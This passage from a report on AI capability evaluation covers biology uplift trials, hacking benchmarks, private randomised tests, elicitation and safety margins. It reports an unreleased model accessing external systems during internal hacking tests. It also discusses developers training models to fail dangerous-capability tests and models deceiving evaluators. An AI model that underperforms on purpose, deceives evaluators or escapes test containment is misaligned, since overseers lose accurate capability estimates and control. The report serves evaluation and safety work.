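With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% in the other group. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after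 seeing how low the completion rates were, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, so the forecasters had underestimated how hard the laboratory work was and overestimated how much the models would help.

#### Hands or advice?

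Tacit knowledge is a common explanation for the failure, but it accounts for less of it than it first seemed to. It is the know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can convey some of this know-how by showing how to handle cells.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on choosing which pieces of DNA to combine, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the last attempt recorded in each notebook, only 33 had the right pieces, 29 of those also had the right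 method, and 12 succeeded.

The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41% (12 out of 29), not 21% (12 out of 56). At that rate, about 25 of the 60 people would have succeeded if all of them had started with the right pieces and method. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. The models had often given wrong advice, especially in reply to poor prompts. In a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

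Wrong advice of this kind shows a limit on the model's ability. A test of virus troubleshooting did not reveal this limit because the test covers different problems. The wrong advice is also partly due to users not eliciting the best help the models could give. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model can help more with a failing experiment when it can see the experiment. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

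The trial by Zhang and colleagues helps separate these causes, because it used models of the same period but involved only work done on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which favours the novices in that comparison. On many tests the models did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were limiting the results.

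Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so newer models cannot explain why AI helped so much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws the same contrast. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that two smaller laboratory studies from 2025, with eight and ten participants, also found no clear evidence of a benefit.

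#### Newer models and harder tests

Nobody has yet repeated the large laboratory trial with the models of late 2026, so it is limited evidence about current models. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step tasks that combine biology with software, including writing instructions for laboratory robots. The leading agents match or exceed human experts on these tasks. If a dangerous task is done mostly on a computer, or can be done by a robot, benchmarks may already leave out little of what it requires.

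Models score lower on tests that include the untidiness of a real laboratory. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) uses 149 changes that scientists made to published procedures during their own experiments. A model has to make each change and adjust all the later steps it affects. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that existing tests often use images and charts chosen for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations.

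| Evidence | Who did the work | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Model alone, written questions | 2025 | Leading model beat 94% of experts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices, computer tasks | Around mid-2025 | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices, laboratory | Mid-2025 | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| *ABC-Bench* | Agents alone, biology and software | Leading models in mid-2026 | Matched or exceeded experts |
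| *BenchBench-Protocol* | Models alone, changes to procedures | Nine models, including Opus 5 | Best score 59.2% |

The laboratory trial is the best available evidence against the claim that gaps between benchmarks and practice come only from developers training for the benchmarks. Models earned excellent scores on a test that developers had little reason to train for, but novices who used the same generation of models got little measurable help. In biology, therefore, the gap does tell us something about dangerous capabilities, and the evidence favours those who emphasise real-world difficulty.

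This offers only limited reassurance. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, but more than half of the novices managed it without AI. Someone with some university training in biology would also ask an AI better questions than the novices and notice more of the mistakes in its answers.

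The trial also left out some demands that a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did the steps as separate tasks instead of one continuous project. For a complete novice working alone, the gap may be larger than the trial suggests.

### Cyberattacks

Some tests of hacking are much closer to the real job, and those that involve finding vulnerabilities leave out hardly anything the real task demands. Mythos Preview, for example, found flaws in programs that people use. Kapoor and colleagues mention that Anthropic's earlier work on Firefox also produced real results, since its main purpose was to get flaws fixed.

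A complete attack also requires the attacker to choose a target, get in, avoid detection and turn the access into money or damage. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview skipped some of these steps by supplying the target and the access. How hard the steps are depends on the victim, so the same model might easily get through an old, unpatched system but fail against a well-defended one.

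Real attacks by criminals and spies involve all of these demands. Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 there was growing evidence, much of it from AI companies' security analyses, that malicious actors and groups associated with states were using AI tools to assist their operations. This evidence is enough to reject the idea that AI's hacking ability exists only in tests.

But such reports cannot supply a success rate to compare with a benchmark score. Victims and investigators record only the attacks they notice, and nobody counts failed attempts. A company can see misuse of its own service but not what people do with a downloaded model. It may also be unclear what the model added, because a skilled group might have carried out the same attack without it, only more slowly. A rise in the number of attacks could mean that models can do new things or that they have made old methods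 cheaper.

Cheap attempts are more useful to an attacker than to most employers. A model that writes acceptable code 5% of the time is nearly useless to a maintainer, who has to review 20 solutions on average to find one worth keeping. A criminal who tries the same attack on 1,000 companies and succeeds with 5% of them has broken into 50, and can see which attacks worked without reviewing each one. Unreliability is one of the main reasons high-scoring models disappoint in offices, but it protects much less against mass attacks like this than against attacks on a single well-guarded target.

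The evidence on hacking therefore favours the view that the gap between benchmarks and practice in ordinary work is uninformative about hacking ability, at least for finding and exploiting security flaws. This is less clear for long attacks on defended networks, which could make heavy demands that benchmarks leave out.

### Which demands do attackers share?

In the worked example, the result depended on whether the missing demands that accounted for 30 points in coding also applied to the dangerous task. The main demands that have come up in the three fields overlap only partly.

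| Demand that tests tend to leave out | Ordinary software work | Cyberattack | Work with pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a project's standards | Essential | Mostly irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Working out what someone wants from a vague request | Common | Less common, since the goal is usually clear | Common for novices, who may not know what to ask |
| Succeeding on most attempts | Important | Important only if failures are costly | Important, since each attempt takes time and materials |
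| Manual skill | None | None | Essential, unless a robot or another person does the work |
| Avoiding detection | None | Often essential | Often essential |

Much of the gap that METR's maintainers found came from code that worked but did not meet a project's standards. Poor style doesn't stop an exploit from working, so little of that 24-point gap applies to estimates of the danger from hacking, even though most of it reflects real difficulty rather than inflated scores. The failures where code did not do its job are more relevant, but an attacker can usually discover them by running the code.

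Biology has more in common with ordinary work, because novices in both struggle to ask the right questions and to tell good answers from bad ones. But its largest extra demand is manual skill, which office work does not require, so the laboratory trial is a far better guide to biology than employers' disappointing experiences with AI.

The argument that disappointing performance in practice is little evidence about dangerous capabilities is thus partly right, but the usual explanation, that benchmark scores are inflated, is incomplete. Inflation accounts for a minor share of the gap in software. The stronger reason not to assume the same gap for dangerous tasks is that attackers and employers need different things from a model. The gap could be smaller or larger for a dangerous task, which may lack the demands that models fail to meet in office work or add harder ones.

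## How can a test be corrected for both errors?

Inflation and elicitation shortfall have different causes, so they need different remedies. Developers find it harder to inflate a score when they can't predict what the test will contain. Testers reduce the shortfall by putting more effort into drawing out the model's best performance, for example by giving it more tokens. Extra tokens don't correct for memorised answers, though, and a model can still run out of tokens on questions that were kept secret.

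Buyers and people who make safety decisions need different scores. Suppose a model completes a job in 6 of 20 ordinary runs, but a skilled team with a large budget can get it to succeed almost every time. A company that will use the model as supplied needs to know the 30% success rate, while someone deciding whether the model is safe to release needs to know what the team achieved, because attackers might put in the same work.

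| | Test for buyers | Test for safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often will it succeed in ordinary use? | What is the most it could do? |
| Main error to avoid | Inflation | Elicitation shortfall |
| Budget | What a customer would spend | What an attacker could spend |
| Human help | Only what a customer would give | Help past incidental obstacles |
| Result to report | Average and its margin of error | Best result, its cost and a safety margin |

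### Private tests drawn at random

A developer who knows what kinds of task a test contains can train for those and neglect the rest, even if the exact questions are secret. Giving every model the same fine-tuning before a test makes comparisons fairer but does not remove the incentive to do this. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats testing as a game between an evaluator and a developer, and analyses what happens when the evaluator also hides the kinds of task.

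The evaluator wants a model that does well on everything that matters to society. If f(θ) is the score of model θ on task f, and μ(f) is that task's share of total importance, the evaluator wants to maximise

**u(θ) = Σ μ(f) · f(θ)**

Neither side knows every task. The evaluator can test only some of them, and the developer may know of others, for example from its own private benchmarks. The game has three steps:

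1. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method for choosing tasks.
2. The developer studies both and picks the model that it expects to score highest.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and posts the score.

If the method always picks the same published tasks, the developer gains nothing by training for any others. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule fully solves this problem, because under any rule an important task outside the test could favour a different model, which the developer would have no reason to choose. Training on the published tasks may happen to improve other abilities, but the test does not reward that improvement.

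Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a private set and uses the result as the score. The developer doesn't know what is in the set, so its best strategy is to do well on average across all the tasks it thinks might come up. These can include tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. The evaluator's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

**4B · TV(μ, π)**

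Here π is the developer's belief about how likely each task is to appear. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when those beliefs match the tasks' true importance and 1 when they do not overlap. B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. A developer with accurate beliefs will therefore choose the best model for society. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the guarantee adds nothing once the distance reaches a quarter. A developer who wrongly expects the test to be mostly coding will still train mostly for coding.

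#### Noise and leakage

A score based on one task is very noisy. If the evaluator averages a model's results on k tasks from a much larger set, the variance of the score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the results between tasks. If the standard deviation between tasks is 20 points, the score has a standard error of 20 points for one task, 10 for four tasks and 2 for a hundred.

However, the developer learns from every task the evaluator uses. Truong and colleagues show that after t rounds of testing, the loss for a developer who started with accurate beliefs is at most 4B · kt/(kt + N), where k is the number of tasks used per round and N is the number that exist. With 400 tasks and eight per round, this bound no longer guarantees anything after 17 rounds, or about four months on a leaderboard that updates weekly. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

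The evaluator has to keep changing the kinds of task the test covers, not just the questions, because the developer is learning which kinds to expect. It can find gaps from users' reports of failures, by auditing which languages and types of reasoning the test includes, or by checking whether the ranking of models depends on the choice of tasks. An evaluator who fixes gaps quickly can safely reveal more tasks. The worst policy is to publish everything and update rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks. Updating is slow, though. HELM, a well-known collection of language model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

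#### The simulation with MMLU-Pro

Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used 48 models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and how much each question depends on each skill. They then simulated a game with 400 tasks, in which the evaluator knew about only four of the skills and could use only 90 tasks.

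When the evaluator published a fixed test, the results for society stayed well below the best possible, however many tasks it published. When the evaluator drew tasks at random instead, a developer who knew about most of the skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible result. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected the test, but rose and then fell if it did.

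The paper's formula for the best number of tasks per round was less successful. With slow correction, it gave about 10 tasks, but 3 worked best in the simulation. With faster correction, it gave about 12, while 34 worked best, though a wide range of numbers worked almost as well.

No real developer took part, so the experiment does not show how companies would respond. It also assumes that a developer divides a fixed capacity among the skills, which guarantees that training for a narrow test harms the others. In practice, training one skill sometimes improves others. The simulation reasonably supports the claim that hidden tasks encourage broader training, but not any estimate of how much. Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking it for faulty questions like those in SWE-bench Verified.

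#### Should a private test reward dangerous skills?

Truong and colleagues recommend random private tests for areas with many unknown risks, including AI safety. But they assume in their game that a higher score on any task is good for society, which is false for skills such as writing exploits. If developers thought a private leaderboard might reward exploits, they would have a reason to train for them, which would turn an untargeted ability into a targeted one. Evaluators can avoid this by promising that dangerous tasks will never count toward a public ranking, and by testing dangerous abilities separately.

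The separate test should still be private, because a developer may want a low score on it. A developer who knew which dangerous tasks it included could train the model to fail those tasks and leave closely related abilities intact. If the tasks are secret, the developer has to weaken the ability more generally to be confident of a low score. Even a leaderboard with only harmless tasks would encourage some dangerous abilities, since models that improve at coding tend to improve at hacking too.

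### Best-effort testing

In best-effort testing, testers try to find the most a model can do. They raise the budget until more tokens stop helping or the cost exceeds what a plausible attacker would pay. They also help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in, because otherwise readers may credit the model with work a person did. They also recommend reporting costs and, where possible, success rates for a given budget, so that readers can judge whether more money would have brought a better result.

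Extra effort can itself inflate a score, as it may have done when Palisade Research improved its agent on InterCode-CTF. If testers have enough tasks, they should develop the agent on one set and score it on another.

Kapoor and colleagues describe "open-world evaluations," in which an agent attempts one or a few long, realistic tasks, possibly with human help, and the testers study its logs instead of relying on a single score. Anthropic's compiler experiment is an example. The compiler passed 99% of a standard set of tests and could handle the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But once its code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else, a problem that the 99% score does not show.

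#### Publishing an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to test whether an agent could handle the bureaucracy of releasing software, so they asked for only a simple app. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, and gave the agent a virtual Mac and the necessary accounts. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50, and they did two dry runs first to find faults.

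The researchers told the agent it was being evaluated. Avoidable requests for help would count against it, but it could, without penalty, ask a human to handle obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. A model can behave differently when it knows it is being tested, but one that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew.

The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, but four of these were due to Apple's rules or a crash in OpenClaw. The only avoidable intervention was over the mislaid credentials. After asking for help, the agent found a stored key and carried on.

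Only $25 of the roughly $1,000 cost was spent on development, and most of the rest was spent on checking Apple's review of the app. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The app had visible faults, including a sound switch that did nothing.

One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the experiment provides no evidence of how the agent would handle a rejection. Blaming the crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent was also a judgement call. One success was still enough reason to warn Apple, which the researchers did four weeks before publishing, because spammers might soon submit apps in bulk. A company that wants an agent to handle all its releases would need many more runs.

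A failure in such a test is harder to interpret. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering in AI research but struggled with other essential parts, such as judging what was good enough to publish and backing out of dead ends. A second model in a different agent program failed in the same ways, so the failures are unlikely to come from a fault in one set-up. But a better method might still bring out more ability, and repeating the test later would not be a clean comparison, because new agents could find descriptions of it online.

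### Safety margins

Since even the best effort may miss something, evaluators can add a safety margin by treating a model as dangerous at a score somewhat below the level that worries them. If that level is 60% on some test, and a model's score could fall short of its true ability by as much as 12 points, they should treat the model as dangerous at 48%, or lower if models are likely to improve before the next test. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind described an "alert threshold" of this kind, meant to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

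The size of the margin is difficult to choose. Anthropic's original 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer between current models and the dangerous level, and set aside 1% of computing for elicitation. The company dropped both figures in October 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer confidently. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also admits that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a substantial shortfall was low.

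A margin based on steady progress can also fail when an ability improves suddenly. Few margins would have covered the jump in exploit-writing from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

### Why it is getting harder to rule out an ability

A low score can rule out a dangerous ability only if any model with that ability would have passed the test. Testers therefore look for tasks that are easier than the dangerous one but necessary for it. A model that can't find errors in a laboratory procedure, for example, probably can't guide a novice through a difficult experiment. Once models pass the easier test, it can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, but passing does not prove that they are dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges this about some of the company's own tests.

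Leading models now pass many of these tests. Kapoor and colleagues quote Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, in which the company wrote that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". One of these judgements came from a survey of 16 of its own researchers.

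METR had a similar problem when it estimated the length of the software tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete half the time. Its best estimate was about 12 hours, but the upper confidence limit was 60 hours, because the model failed too few of METR's tasks to allow a precise estimate. Longer tasks would help but take a lot of work to prepare. If two skilled people each attempted 50 tasks of 32 hours to set a human standard, they would need 3,200 hours in total.

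In August, after tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking ability, a category in its safety framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

#### Replacements for saturated tests

Traditional reasoning benchmarks use only text, are easy to grade, and contain tasks that human experts can do within hours and better than AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that designers must now give up at least one of these features. They could include pictures, which still gave models trouble. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models at which step in the manual each part first appears, the best models got only about 40% right. Designers could also use much longer tasks, have people judge AI work through existing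 institutions such as law reviews and writing contests, or set problems that no human has solved but whose answers a program can check.

These ideas are better for tracking progress than for ruling out danger. A model might be able to help with a biological attack long before it can solve an open problem in mathematics, so failing at the mathematics would not show that it is safe. Long, realistic tasks with expert judges are more useful for safety decisions if they resemble the dangerous activity.

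Evaluators can also run trials with human participants, survey experts or give outside reviewers access to confidential information. Trials show most directly how much a model helps people, but they are so slow that newer models may be released before the results are published, as happened with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Surveys and reviews are faster but depend on the judgement and independence of the people involved.

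### What safety frameworks require in 2026

The most specific requirement is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can sign it voluntarily or show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

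According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how people are likely to use the model. Suitable measures include fine-tuning the model and changing its computing budget, tools and prompts. Matching what misusers could do is also one of the conditions for treating a test result as an upper limit on misuse.

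OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both the EU code and a California law on frontier AI. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability, because later tools and techniques may bring out more. It also applies safety margins, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The framework does not set the size of the margins or a minimum level of elicitation effort, so outsiders have few specific commitments to hold the company to.

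The framework is weakest on manipulation, one of the abilities developers are least likely to train for. OpenAI is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and believes monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch influence campaigns on OpenAI's own service, but it does not measure a model's full ability to manipulate people.

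Anthropic's October 2024 policy required testers to match the expected efforts of potential attackers when eliciting a model's abilities. The version that took effect in July 2026 sets no particular standard for elicitation. It commits Anthropic to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publishing a risk report every three to six months. An outside review is compulsory only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's board of trustees can request a review in other cases.

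*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores are only a rough guide to the current rules on elicitation, because the criteria cover risk management as a whole and some companies have since revised their frameworks.

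Stronger elicitation can also create risks during the test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal hacking tests. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Testers who give a capable model more time, better tools and fewer restrictions also need better ways to contain it.
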